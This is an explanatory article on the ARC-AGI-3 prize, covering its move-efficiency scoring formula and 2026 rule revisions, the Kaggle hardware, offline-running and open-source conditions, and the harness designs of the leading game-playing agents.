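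The level score is the ratio of the baseline to the AI's moves, squared. With a baseline of 10, an AI that takes 10 moves scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Without the squaring, 20 moves would score 50%, which the foundation considered too generous for play that is clearly worse than a person's. The foundation modelled RHAE on Success weighted by Path Length, a robot navigation measure that compares the shortest route with the route the robot took but doesn't square the ratio.

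No level can score more than 115%. If people need 20 moves and an AI finds a bug that finishes the level in two, the squared ratio is 100, enough to make up for failures on every other level of the game. The cap prevents this but still gives an AI some credit for playing better than people.

The game score is an average of the level scores, with each level weighted by its number. A level that the AI doesn't complete scores zero. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so the first level is worth less than 5% and the last two are worth more than half. The foundation wanted tutorial levels to count for little because an AI may get through them by luck.

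The foundation scores each level separately because levels differ so much in length. In the game vc33, people need about 50 moves for level 6 but fewer than five for level 1. If the foundation added up the moves for the whole game instead, five wasted moves on level 6 would lower the score as much as taking twice as many moves as people do on level 1. Separate scores also make it easier to see where an agent went wrong.

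Each game's score is also capped at the weighted share of levels completed. An AI that completes the first five of six levels gets at most 15/21, or 71.4%, however few moves it makes. Without this cap, scoring 115% on each of those five levels would earn it 82.1%. The total score is the plain average over all games, so a game with ten levels counts the same as a game with six.

In symbols, let h be the human baseline for a level and a the AI's moves. If the AI completes the first k of n levels, then, as in the version printed in *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that play the games:

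level score S = the smaller of 1.15 and (h/a)²

game score = the smaller of (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n) and (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + k·Sₖ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

### A worked example

Here is an invented six-level game. The points in the last column are the level score times the weight.

| Level | Human baseline | AI's moves | Squared ratio | Level score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
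| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 3 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 50 | 40 | 1.56 | 1.15 | 6 | 6.90 |
| Total | 165 | 200 | | | 21 | 17.07 |

The AI scores 17.07 out of 21 points, or 81.3%. It loses the most points on level 5, where it took twice as many moves as the human baseline. On level 6 it took ten fewer moves than the baseline, but the cap limits its score to 6.9 points, 0.9 above the normal 6.

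If the AI never finishes level 6, its score falls to 10.17/21, or 48.4%, whether it gave up on that level immediately or came within one move of finishing it.

Now suppose that the AI finishes the whole game and takes only 40 moves on level 5, matching the baseline there. It has used 160 moves in total, five fewer than the sum of the human baselines, but scores only 99.1%. It lost 1.08 points by taking five extra moves on level 3, slightly more than it gained on level 6. To reach 100%, it would have to finish level 3 in 23 moves instead of 25.

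### The cap in the technical paper

Readers who check this example against the technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, may get a different answer. The paper's formula caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 before squaring it, so a level can score up to 1.15², or 132.25%. The AI in the table would then score 86.2%. But the text next to the formula gives a maximum of 115% per level, and so does the foundation's online guide.

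The official scorer uses the 115% maximum. *OPINE-World* (2026), another paper on an agent for these games, gives a formula that squares before capping and says the official scorecards use it. *VISTA* (2026), which reports results from the official scorer, gives the same formula.

The order matters to anyone close to winning, because extra credit on some levels can make up for slow play on others. An AI that earned the maximum score on the first five levels of a six-level game could take 127% more moves than people on the last level and still score 100% under the printed formula, but only 26% more under the formula in use.

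### What 100% requires

The total score is the average of the scores on all the games. Each game's score is capped at 100%, so the total reaches 100% only if every game's score does.

A single unfinished level is therefore enough to lose the prize. If an entrant plays 54 of the 55 competition games perfectly and misses only the last level of the remaining game, which has six levels, it scores 99.5% and doesn't win the $700,000.

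Every game has at least six levels, so there are at least 330 levels in total. If an agent had a 99% chance of completing each one, independently of the others, it would complete them all only about 4% of the time. At 99.9% per level, it would still miss at least one more than a quarter of the time. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, since an agent that misunderstands one kind of rule may fail wherever that rule appears. Even so, reaching 100% requires more reliability than any individual tester had to show.

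The requirement on moves is a little less strict. *Witness* (2026), a paper that borrows the metric for a different set of puzzles, points out that an AI can make up for extra moves on one level by using fewer on another, though it can never make up for an unsolved level. ARC Prize's explanation that a 100% score means the AI "beat every level of every environment at or above" median human efficiency is therefore not quite right.

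The next table shows how much room this leaves in a six-level game. It assumes the AI earns the full 115% on the other five levels, which requires about 7% fewer moves than the baseline on each.

| The one slow level | Most moves allowed, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | No limit |
| Level 2 | No limit |
| Level 3 | 3.16 times |
| Level 4 | 1.66 times |
| Level 5 | 1.38 times |
| Level 6 | 1.26 times |

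The first five levels earn 15 × 1.15 = 17.25 points, so level 6 must supply the other 3.75 of the 21 points needed. Level 6 has a weight of 6, so the AI needs a level score of at least 0.625, which means using no more than 1.26 times the baseline number of moves. If people took 50 moves, the AI can take up to 63.

An entrant's AI could use this by exploring freely on level 1, where wasted moves lower the score only a little, and then applying what it has learned to finish the later levels in fewer moves. But later levels add new mechanics that also need some exploration, and the AI has moves to spare only if it uses fewer than the typical successful person on most of the game.

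### The objections of March 2026

The rules at launch were stricter. The baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of moves, and no level could score more than 100%. Critics quickly objected that under these rules "matching humans" meant matching nearly the best person on every level. One critic estimated that a typical person would score about 27%, assuming they complete 60% of the levels and take 1.5 times as many moves as the second-best player (0.6 × (1/1.5)²). The 60% was a guess, and the calculation ignores the extra weight of later levels.

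The baseline for each game came from the second-best of the roughly ten people who tried it. Some critics assumed it came from the second-best of all 486 participants, which made the rule sound worse than it was. Chollet replied that even the best first-time player was well short of the optimum, that the baseline was "very achievable", and that most people in the online discussion would beat it. That may be true of people who discuss AI benchmarks online, but it doesn't show how the average tester would score.

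The squaring also drew complaints. An AI that needs 13 moves where a person needed 10 scores only 59%. Very different performances can also produce the same score. In a six-level game, an AI that matches people on level 1 and then gets stuck scores 1/21, or 4.8%. An AI that completes all six levels but takes about 4.6 times as many moves as people gets the same score, though most of us would call it much more capable.

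Chollet answered that the metric should discount brute force and reward progress on the harder levels. This is reasonable for a test of learning, especially after a brute-force search won the preview contest. The squaring was not the main reason for the very low scores in March. Without it, the best frontier model, which scored 0.5%, would have scored at most about 7%, because the average of a set of ratios can't be higher than the square root of the average of their squares.

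momom2, who wrote after the rules had changed, complained that RHAE is informative only close to human performance and is in practice almost a yes-or-no test. The first part is largely right. An AI that improves from five times the human baseline to four times gains about two percentage points, while one that improves from 1.25 times the baseline to the baseline itself gains 36. But "almost yes-or-no" is an exaggeration, because an AI that takes 10% more moves than people on every level still scores 83%. For a prize that requires 100%, it also makes sense to have a scale that is most sensitive near the top.

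Another complaint was that the foundation told AI models to win without telling them to use few moves. The foundation replied that people got the same instructions. The comparison still isn't perfectly even, because people have other reasons to avoid pointless moves, such as boredom and a time limit. But this objection matters little for the contest, because entrants can read the scoring rules and design their agents accordingly.

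In its own tests of frontier models, the foundation also stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level, to save money. In the paper, it calls the effect on scores negligible because a level completed at that pace would earn only 4%. But levels come in order, so a model stopped on one level may not reach the later ones. For example, a model might take 51 moves on a first level with a baseline of 10, then understand the game and match people on the other five levels. It would score 95% without the cut-off, but zero with it if stopping the model ends its game, as the paper's wording suggests. Such a recovery may be rare, but the foundation gives no data on how often it happens.

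### Thinking time

RHAE also doesn't count the time an AI spends thinking between moves. The foundation argues that people and machines both make moves, whereas a second of human thought is hard to compare with a second of computing. Counting moves also partly accounts for risk, because each move in an unfamiliar game can be a mistake.

AI systems can take far longer than people to play a game. *Workspace Optimization* (Sarafian, Kaplun and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamTeam, a system in which six AI agents study a game together and write code to predict what each move will do. On average, it spent 205 seconds and generated about 26,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per move. It made 444 moves per game, or roughly a day of play. The people who finished a game in the foundation's study typically took about eight minutes.

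An AI that matches people on RHAE has not necessarily learned as fast as they did, or with as little computation. It may have saved moves by doing far more calculation than people could do under a 20-minute limit. Even with heavy calculation, DreamTeam scored only 38.4% on the public games. Sarafian and colleagues suggest that people carry what they learn from one level to the next with almost no effort, while their system has to rebuild part of its understanding each time.

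### The revision of 14 April

The foundation changed two of the rules three weeks after the launch. It moved the baseline on each level from the second-best player to the median player and raised the cap on a level score from 100% to 115% (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026).

ARC Prize changed the baseline to reduce the effect of luck. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice before they could see which route was shortest, and a wrong guess made it impossible to finish in the fewest moves. A player who guesses right can easily come second out of ten. The median is less sensitive to such lucky runs than the second-best result.

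The higher cap was a response to players who did very well overall but still missed 100%. On the forecasting site Manifold, a user of the page *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* reported finishing an eight-level game in 469 moves, against baselines totaling 577, but scoring 76.6% because of a couple of slow levels. Under the old cap, the moves saved on the other levels did not raise the score.

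Raising the cap would have helped this player only so much. It can increase a score by at most 15% of its value, so with the old baselines the player would still have had no more than 88.1%. Anything beyond that would have had to come from the easier median baseline. (Another user on the same page concluded that an AI could now score up to 115% on the benchmark. That figure applies only to single levels.)

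According to ARC Prize, the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. That was a large relative increase for AI, since the best model had scored only 0.5% in March, but it looks surprisingly small for people. If five players complete a level in 30, 40, 50, 60 and 90 moves, the baseline moves from the second-best player's 40 to the median player's 50, and the median player's score rises from 64% to 100%. The foundation did not explain how it arrived at a single figure for both groups. The increase for people may be small because the second-best and median players' move counts were usually much closer than in this example.

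On the same day, the foundation released new versions of 15 of the 25 public games, which makes scores from before and after the revision harder to compare. This affected Sarafian and colleagues' comparison of DreamTeam with an earlier system from the company Symbolica. DreamTeam led by 2.3 points across all 25 games, but by 3.4 points on the ten that had not changed.

The new baseline also made no difference on levels that only two or three people completed. The second-best of three players is the median, and when there are only two, the foundation's rule counts the slower one as the median. On five of the 25 public games, only two or three testers reached the end, so the old and new rules pick the same player for the last level of each, which has the most weight.

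## How to enter: hardware, internet and open-source conditions

Entrants submit a program to Kaggle, which runs it on the hidden games using its own machines, without an internet connection, and returns a score. The submission must therefore contain everything the program needs, including the weights (trained parameters) of any model it uses, and the program must finish within nine hours.

### From registration to review

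The contest took submissions for just over seven months. ARC Prize published most of the dates below. The deadline for new entrants comes from *Competition Launch*, a notice by 71North, a university innovation studio.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Competition opens |
| 30 June | First milestone, for code already public |
| 30 September | Second milestone, for code already public |
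| 26 October | Last day for new entrants |
| 2 November | Submissions due |
| 8 November | Papers due |
| 4 December | Results |

An entrant first opens a Kaggle account, accepts the competition's rules and creates an access token, which lets the starter kit send code to the account. The Kaggle rules cover matters such as team size and the number of daily submissions, and the foundation's own conditions also apply.

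The entrant next writes the agent by filling in two functions in ARC Prize's starter kit. One receives the frames so far and returns the next move, and the other decides when to stop playing. The kit's default agent moves at random and normally scores zero, but running it confirms that the rest of the setup works. Once downloaded, the public games run on the entrant's own computer with the same game engine that Kaggle uses.

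Entering an agent in the contest takes two runs on Kaggle. The first starts when the entrant uploads the agent, and it only checks that the code executes without errors. The entrant then opens the program on the Kaggle website, clicks "Submit to Competition" and selects the output file. This starts the second run, in which the agent plays the hidden games and earns a score on the public leaderboard. Kaggle limits the number of these second runs per day. SciLayer Systems' *ARC-AGI-3 Kaggle Gateway Deployment Specification*, a guide by one entrant, lists seven of the nine versions of an agent as still waiting for the daily quota.

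Entrants also choose which of their submissions count in the end, so a team can select two versions in case one does poorly. One of Frieder's selected submissions used weights given extra training by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), but the program switched to those weights only after six hours of play.

The team then publishes its code and methods. The foundation gives the entry an official score on the private games only after publication, and the foundation's technical staff review the entry before any prize money is paid.

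### What fits on the card

Entrants can choose between four kinds of machine: one with no graphics chip (GPU), one with two Nvidia T4s, one with a single P100, and one with an Nvidia RTX PRO 6000. The T4s are the default. ARC Prize reserves the RTX PRO 6000 for the ARC-AGI-3 track and advises against using it for early experiments, because it uses up an entrant's GPU allowance faster. Kaggle turns off the internet in every session with a GPU. (71North advertised the track as having H100s, a more expensive data-centre chip, but the official list has none.)

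*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026), a paper by an independent entrant, gives the full limits as one RTX PRO 6000 GPU with 96 gigabytes (GB) of memory, 176 GB of RAM, and nine hours for the entire set of games. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports that entrants on the ARC-AGI-2 track get four L4 GPUs with 24 GB each and twelve hours. The total GPU memory is also 96 GB, but a large model has to be split across the four GPUs.

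The card's memory largely determines which models a team can use. A model's weights take up this much space:

memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

Developers usually release models at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. At that precision, 96 GB holds at most 48 billion parameters. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits raises the maximum to 192 billion, and rounding to 3 bits raises it to 256 billion. Here is the calculation for three open-weight models.

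| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | At 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 10.1 GB |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | 45 GB |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 176 billion | 352 GB | 88 GB | 66 GB |

In practice the limits are lower, because the card must also hold the model's working memory of each game in progress. Banwait played up to ten games at once and let the history of each grow to 118,000 tokens before cutting the oldest part. If this memory takes 20 GB, a round number chosen for illustration, the remaining 76 GB can hold 38 billion parameters at 16 bits, 152 billion at 4 bits or about 203 billion at 3 bits. The largest model in the table then fits at 3 bits but not at 4. Frieder removed some of that model's parameters and stored most of the rest at 3 bits.

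Coarser rounding also makes a model less accurate, so the largest model that fits isn't necessarily the best choice. Most of these options don't fit on the smaller machines. The P100 has only 16 GB of memory, as *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) notes, although ARC Prize describes it as a "big-memory GPU". Even GPT-OSS-120B at 3 bits needs nearly three times that much.

### Nine hours for 110 games

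RHAE doesn't count the time an agent spends thinking, but the nine-hour limit still restricts it. If a Kaggle run covers 110 games, as Aioanei and colleagues report, an agent that plays them one after another has less than five minutes for each. People who finished a game in the foundation's study typically took eight minutes.

Agents can save time by playing several games at once, because a GPU can generate text for ten games in much less than ten times as long as it takes for one. But time is still short. Banwait's agent took 8.2 hours to play the 25 public games, and the hidden set is more than four times as large.

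The nine-hour limit excludes the slowest systems. DreamTeam, the group of six AI agents described earlier, needed about a day per game, so it would not finish even one. The number of tokens a system can generate is also limited. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports that a model with 27 billion parameters generates about 490 tokens per second on the ARC-AGI-2 hardware. At that speed, it would generate about 16 million tokens in nine hours, or 144,000 per game. DreamTeam used about 26,000 tokens per move, so it would run out after five moves. The RTX PRO 6000 may well be faster than the four L4s, but it would have to be about 80 times as fast to run DreamTeam.

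ARC Prize's own example shows the same problem. *GPT OSS on Kaggle* describes a ready-made agent built on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and warns that the model runs slowly on this card. It advises entrants to use the model only when a move needs reasoning. It also suggests limiting the agent to 50 moves per game and showing the model only the last two steps. Some people needed 39 moves for the first level of ls20 alone, so an agent limited to 50 has almost no chance of finishing the game. The template is a starting point for experiments and is unlikely to win without changes.

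### How entries fail

Many entries fail before their agent makes a move. The validation run is a weak test because the agent doesn't have to play. The program can pass by writing a results file with one made-up row. In the second, hidden run, the agent has to connect to a local server called the gateway, which provides the games. According to SciLayer Systems, many teams submit agents that try to reach the foundation's public server over the internet instead. These entries pass validation but fail the hidden run, and Kaggle displays a generic system error message. After SciLayer Systems fixed the connection, its first working version scored 0.03 and the next scored 0.00.

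Entrants also have to install all software from files that they attach or that come with the competition data. A program that downloads a package when it starts will work on the entrant's laptop but fail on Kaggle.

An agent that gets stuck on one game can prevent the gateway from producing its scorecard before the deadline. The whole run then fails, including the games the agent played well, so ARC Prize recommends a low time limit for each game. The agent loses some points on games where it was still making progress, but far fewer than it would lose if the run failed.

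ARC Prize's assurance that whatever works locally also works on Kaggle holds for the games, which run on the same engine, but not for memory and time, which depend on the machine, or for scores. ARC Prize reported that Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, who came third at the June milestone, found results on the public games to be an unreliable guide to the leaderboard.

In Banwait's results, the agent scored 63.5% in one pass through the public games but 16.53% on the hidden games. The foundation says the hidden games are harder, and the agent also had much less time for each, so it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed to the drop.

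Banwait's first attempt, which did far worse, adapted Prime Agent, an openly available harness. Its developers had reported 95.5% on the public games with Claude Opus 5, a closed model. Banwait's version used an open-weight model instead and scored between 0.00% and 0.27% on the hidden games. Across ten games, the model restarted levels more than 350 times and never reached a goal. Entrants who copy a successful harness from outside the contest will probably have to rebuild much of it.

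### What a team has to give away

ARC Prize requires entrants to release their own code and methods under a public-domain licence such as CC0 or MIT-0. Under CC0, authors give up their copyright as far as the law allows, while MIT-0 lets anyone reuse the code without naming the author. *Explore Before You Solve*, for example, comes with a notebook under CC0.

Other people's code has looser terms. It needs an open-source licence that allows public sharing, and the foundation gives Apache-2.0 and GPLv3 as examples. Anyone who distributes a modified GPLv3 program must license the result under GPLv3. A team that builds on such a program can put its own additions in the public domain, but must release the combined program under GPLv3.

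As in 2025, teams publish their methods before they get their official scores. Until then, they have only the public leaderboard to judge whether they have won. On the ARC-AGI-2 track, ARC Prize removes prize contenders from the competition if they don't publish.

The foundation has sole discretion over awards, so it can refuse an agent that reached 100% through a bug in the games, for example, but it hasn't published a list of grounds for refusal. ARC Prize also doesn't explain how the word "first" in the Grand Prize terms would apply if two teams' official scores, released together after the deadline, were both perfect. The earlier submission would presumably win, but that is a guess.

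### Downloaded weights, private models and borrowed training data

A team that downloads an open-weight model under Apache-2.0 and runs it unchanged faces little risk under the open-source conditions. The June winners used models of this general kind, from the Qwen and Gemma families, and the foundation paid them. The model's maker doesn't matter either. Teams can use OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, for which the foundation supplies the template, though not OpenAI's closed models. Similarly, Frieder's agents ran on Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, with a Qwen model instead of an OpenAI one.

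Other licences are less clear. Many open-weight models use licences their makers wrote. Meta's Llama licence, for example, allows public sharing but requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Most people in the open-source movement would not call that an open-source licence. The foundation's rules on third-party material cover "code or methods" and don't mention weights. Banwait took them to mean that all weights must be open source, which is the safer reading for anyone who wants the prize money.

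Weights that a team has trained further are even harder to classify, because they are partly the team's work and partly the original developer's. The publication rule clearly covers the training method. The rules also require a "reproducible" submission, which could mean that others can rerun the finished agent or that they can repeat the training. Repeating the training would also require the training data, which the rules don't mention.

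A proprietary model is ineligible for a prize even if it runs offline. For example, a start-up with a private 30-billion-parameter model that fits on the GPU could load the weights onto Kaggle and compete for a place on the leaderboard, but it would have to release the model publicly to collect a prize. If it had licensed the model from another company, it would need the owner's consent to release it.

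Entrants can still use closed models before the run, since the internet ban applies to the evaluation. The foundation's rules don't stop a team from having Claude write its agent's code, or from having GPT-6 Astra play the public games and then training a small model on the recordings, which is called distillation. However, companies that sell access to closed models commonly forbid customers to use the output to build competing models, so the team might follow the foundation's rules and still break its contract with the model's maker. The foundation's rules don't address this case. A team that plans to depend on such data would do well to ask the foundation before the deadline, since it can refuse a prize for reasons it has not listed.

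### The case for the conditions and against them

Hidden games are useful only as long as nobody can train on them. A closed model runs on its maker's computers, so allowing one to compete would send every frame of the 55 prize games to an outside company. The internet ban also prevents entrants from cheating more simply, by having the program forward the frames to a person who plays the game remotely. Entrants can still learn a little about the hidden games from their scores, as in the earlier contests.

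Openness also makes results easier to reproduce, because published code and downloaded weights don't change. A company can change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, and the o3 that OpenAI later released was not the version that had passed 85% in 2024. But outsiders can rerun a winning agent only on the public games, so they still have to trust the foundation's report of the score that decides the prize.

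The hardware limit keeps teams' spending on the run itself almost equal. Without some limit, a rich team could buy a higher score by running a larger model for longer. GPT-6 Astra's September run cost about $470 for each of the 55 semi-private games, according to ARC Prize's figures. Even if renting an RTX PRO 6000 cost $10 an hour, a full Kaggle run would cost $90, or less than a dollar per game.

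Money still matters before the run because the rules don't limit spending on training. A team with its own GPU cluster can try hundreds of variations for every one that a student can afford. The base models cost far more to develop than the prize is worth, but their makers give the weights away, which makes the limit on the run fairer to small teams.

The conditions exclude the strongest systems. When the foundation announced the results, the best eligible agent had scored 72.56%, while OpenAI's closed GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% outside the contest with a special setup, as Faisal reported. The prize is therefore a misleading test of whether AI can match people on these games.

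The objection is weaker as a criticism of the prize itself. ARC Prize says its mission is to make advanced solutions freely available to researchers, and paying OpenAI $700,000 for a system that nobody else can inspect would not serve that mission. The foundation could have added a prize category for closed models, as it effectively did in the 2025 preview, but the preview put only three hidden games at risk, which the foundation could replace much more easily than 55.

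To qualify, a company that published a frontier model's weights would also have to fit the model on the card. Even at 3 bits per parameter, a model with more than 256 billion parameters is too large, before counting the memory needed to play. The hardware limit is harder to justify than the licence requirement. It keeps costs down and gives everyone the same machine, but the choice of a single 96 GB card is arbitrary, and a somewhat larger card would allow better models without exposing any hidden games.

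It also changes what entrants work on. Much of Frieder's system is devoted to making a large model run on a small machine. It uses fewer bits and fewer parameters, has a second model draft text to speed up the first, and moves old history into the host's ordinary memory. This is useful to anyone who wants to run a strong model without renting a data centre, but a team that spends its summer on it has less time for the benchmark's central question of how a system can learn an unfamiliar game in as few moves as a person.

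## How the leading agents played within the limits

The best score on the hidden games rose from about 1% at the end of June 2026 to 72.56% in the final results. Most of the agents described here used an open-weight language model that wrote and ran Python code to study a game, then sent its moves. They differed in which model they used, how they kept track of what they had learned, and how much text they could generate in nine hours.

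| Agent | Date in 2026 | Score | Where it earned the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reki | 30 June | 0.87% | Hidden games on Kaggle |
| The Duck (Tufa Labs) | 30 June | 1.21% | Hidden games on Kaggle |
| Sarbloh (Banwait) | November | 16.53% | Hidden games on Kaggle |
| Tufa Labs' final entry | 4 December | 72.56% | Final results |
| Frieder's agent | 4 December | 75.56% | Public leaderboard |

The last two scores come from different rankings, which is how Tufa Labs could win with the lower number.

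### A searchable history: the Duke harness

The idea of letting a model study its own play with code is older than the contest. Before the March launch, Alexis Fox and her colleagues Wang, Rosu and Dhingra at Duke University built a harness that keeps a complete record of the game and gives the model ordinary programming tools to read, search and run code on that record.

A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once (its *context*), and a few hundred moves on a 64-by-64 grid soon fill it. The Duke harness lets the model look back at earlier moves at any time. In ls20, for example, it could write a few lines of code to list every move on which the key turned, and find that the player had stepped on the white plus each time.

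The results were very uneven. In the foundation's tests, described in *ARC-AGI-3*, the harness lifted Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but left it at 0.0% on bp35. Most human testers got well into bp35, so its early levels aren't beyond an ordinary player. A likely explanation is that the record contains only what the model has already tried. Searching it helps a model that has seen something informative and lost track of it, but not one that hasn't found out anything yet. (The foundation picked these two games to make a point about harnesses, so they are probably near the extremes.)

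The company Symbolica dealt with the memory problem differently. In its harness, Arcgentica, a coordinating agent hands tasks to other agents, which play the game and report back in short summaries. The coordinator never interacts with the game directly, so its context fills slowly. However, a summary can leave out a detail that later matters. Arcgentica solved all three games that were public before the launch, but Banwait's comparison of published systems gives it a score of 36.1% on the full public set, also with Opus 4.6.

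Opus 4.6 is a closed model, so neither system could compete for the prize in this form. But according to Hamza Faisal's article on the ARC Prize results, Fox and co-authors later won first place in the paper track with the same idea, a complete history that the model searches with code. Lencevicius (2026) calls their system PRO-LONG in *When the harness decides success*. Papers had to describe a working Kaggle entry, so the group must also have made a version that runs offline.

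### The June milestone

Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize with The Duck, an agent that ran Qwen 3.6 27B, a small model for the contest. At 8 bits per parameter, the model takes up about 27 GB, which leaves most of the GPU's memory free. The team included Dries Smit, whose StochasticGoose had won the 2025 preview. Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026) also lists Tufa Labs founder Benjamin Crouzier as a member, along with Jeroen Cottaar, Stefano Viel and Michal Tesnar.

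According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*, the agent's harness turns the state of the game into Python variables, and the model works in a live Python session. The model reasons about the board, runs code, makes a move, looks at the result and repeats. At each point it chooses whether to view the board as a picture, as a grid of characters, or through a tool that zooms in on one region. When the context fills up, the harness drops the oldest messages but keeps the instructions and recent history, so the agent can keep playing indefinitely.

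The agent also carries a structured note from turn to turn, listing its current ideas about how the game works, what the goal is and what each action does, and its open questions. Tufa Labs configured the harness to keep the model's earlier reasoning too, but Lencevicius cites another competitor's audit, which found that the published code never passes this reasoning to the model. If the audit is right, the winning agent had to rely on its note, its code and the recent visible messages.

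Reki, in second place, prompts Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model that can read images, on each turn instead of writing code. The prompt includes recent frames, and the model returns a short structured answer with what changed, a brief plan and the next one to four moves. About every ten steps, Reki updates a written reflection on the game. Fixed rules handle some of the clicking. They favour small, rare-coloured shapes that look like buttons, and if clicks on one type of object have never changed anything, the agent stops clicking on that type for the rest of the level.

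The third-place agent, Murad's "forge", works in much the same way. Murad added a generator that proposes several moves, an arbiter that scores them, and an optional prompt that makes the model choose safe, reversible moves when it is unsure. The highest-scoring version had all three switched off. Tufa Labs told ARC Prize that it also found that hand-made tools hurt the model, and that its gains came from better base models and from using images.

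These reports agree, but scores near 1% are a poor basis for judging what works. The Duck beat Reki by 0.34 percentage points. An agent gains more than that, 0.39 points, by completing the first three levels of a single seven-level game at human pace (6/28 of one game, divided by the 55 games in the average). Good or bad luck in one game could therefore have decided first place or made a useful tool look harmful.

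### What later teams took from The Duck

Lencevicius reports that all three winners of the second milestone, on 30 September, built on The Duck's published harness. The milestone prizes had worked as the foundation intended, because Tufa Labs published in June and its rivals spent the summer extending its work. Reuse was already common by then, as Reki and forge had both started from the foundation's GPT-OSS-120B template and swapped in a different model.

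Competitors found The Duck easier to copy than to improve. Makarov added one layer at a time to a harness based on it, and almost every addition scored no better than the original, within the normal variation between runs. Canivel tried replacing old messages with summaries while keeping the model's reasoning, and separately tried a structured ledger of what the agent had learned, but both experiments were inconclusive.

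There was still a good reason to work on memory. Lencevicius, a researcher at Microsoft, tested what happens when a harness drops old messages, as The Duck does. In an artificial task, a model saw a fact early on and needed it much later to choose among ten options. With old messages dropped, the model succeeded in all 200 episodes when it could look the fact up again, which it did, but in only 15 of 200 (7.5%) when it couldn't, which is no better than guessing. With the full history, it made no mistakes in either condition.

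Games fall between these two conditions. An agent can look at the current board again without using a move, but to relearn what a white plus does it must step on one, which takes moves. It can't return to a completed level. So an agent that forgets a rule scores lower even if it eventually recovers.

Inviting the model to take notes raised its success rate only to 28.5%, because the notes still contained the fact in just 21.5% of episodes. When they did, the model used it every time. The model had trouble knowing what to write down, and a harness that only gives it a place to take notes doesn't solve that.

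### Describing the board: Sarbloh's 16.53%

Banwait's agent, Sarbloh, reached 16.53% with a larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Banwait argues that agents fail mainly because they misread the board, and rarely because they plan badly. In a preliminary test on the first level of ls20, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 moves without finishing when it received the grid as 4,096 numbers. It finished in 12 to 24 moves when it received a picture of the board, and in six when it also had a description of the parts and could write code. Each condition had only one trial, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the gap between the first condition and the others is very large.

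Sarbloh therefore has ordinary code, with no trained parameters, analyse each frame before the model receives it. The code presents geometry as fact: which objects the player can reach and in how many steps, what encloses what, and whether one shape is a rotated or enlarged copy of another. In ls20, this shows that the key in the corner of the screen is a rotated copy of the figure at the goal. The code presents an object's purpose as a guess, with a test that takes one move. One guess might be that a certain square is the player, which the model can test by pressing an arrow key to see whether the square moves.

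The caution about purposes is justified, because an agent that treated the code's guesses as facts would often start a game with a false belief about what it was controlling. On the 23 public games that Banwait had not used to develop it, the code identified the player's figure in 6 of 14 keyboard games and the gauge of remaining moves in 10 of 20 games. Only 7 of the 29 objects it took for clickable handles responded to a click.

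The model then acts by writing Python. It can model a level, search for a route and send up to 100 moves at once, with a prediction of what each will do. The harness records the first wrong prediction but lets the sequence continue, so a bad plan can waste many moves. The harness stops the sequence early if the same move changes nothing twice in a row, which usually means the player has hit a wall.

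The best score on the hidden games rose in stages as Banwait changed the system:

| Main change | Best score so far |
|---|---|
| First version, adapted from Prime Agent | 0.27% |
| Faster text generation | 5.14% |
| Planning and moving in one Python tool | 5.65% |
| Dropping old history by a fixed rule | 6.06% |
| Notes that survive when history is dropped | 10.98% |
| Code that analyses the board, with further memory changes | 16.53% |

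This supports the argument about perception less than it first appears to. Faster text generation and lasting notes each added almost as much as the final step, which also included changes to memory. On the public games, the score was 59.4% without the board analysis and 63.5% with it, but with only one full run of each, the difference could easily be chance.

Banwait also presents Sarbloh's 16.53% as a 13.7-fold improvement on The Duck's 1.21%, but most of that gain may well come from the new model, since The Duck used a much smaller one. When Banwait ran both harnesses with the same model on the same GPU, Sarbloh completed 143 of the 183 public levels and The Duck 129. Sarbloh's lead was larger early on, at 97 levels to 63 after two hours. It ran without its board analysis in this comparison, so the full version might have had a somewhat larger lead.

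### The final ranking

Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came second. The order was reversed on ARC-AGI-2, which Chen won with 91.25%. The two Kaggle contests drew a combined 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries, according to Faisal's article on the ARC Prize results, so luck is unlikely to explain why the same two teams led both. Building agents for static puzzles and building them for games seem to take many of the same skills.

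The winning score is about 60 times what The Duck scored four months before the entry deadline. The article credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test, but that explanation is too general to account for a rise of that size. Better open-weight models must account for some of it, as Tufa Labs had said of its gains in June.

Frieder and Banwait both used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on the same kind of GPU with the same nine-hour limit, but their agents scored 75.56% and 16.53% on hidden games. (Frieder gives the model's size as 176 billion parameters and Banwait as 125 billion, so they may have used different versions.) The 59-point difference must come largely from the harness, any further training, and how efficiently each system used the GPU.

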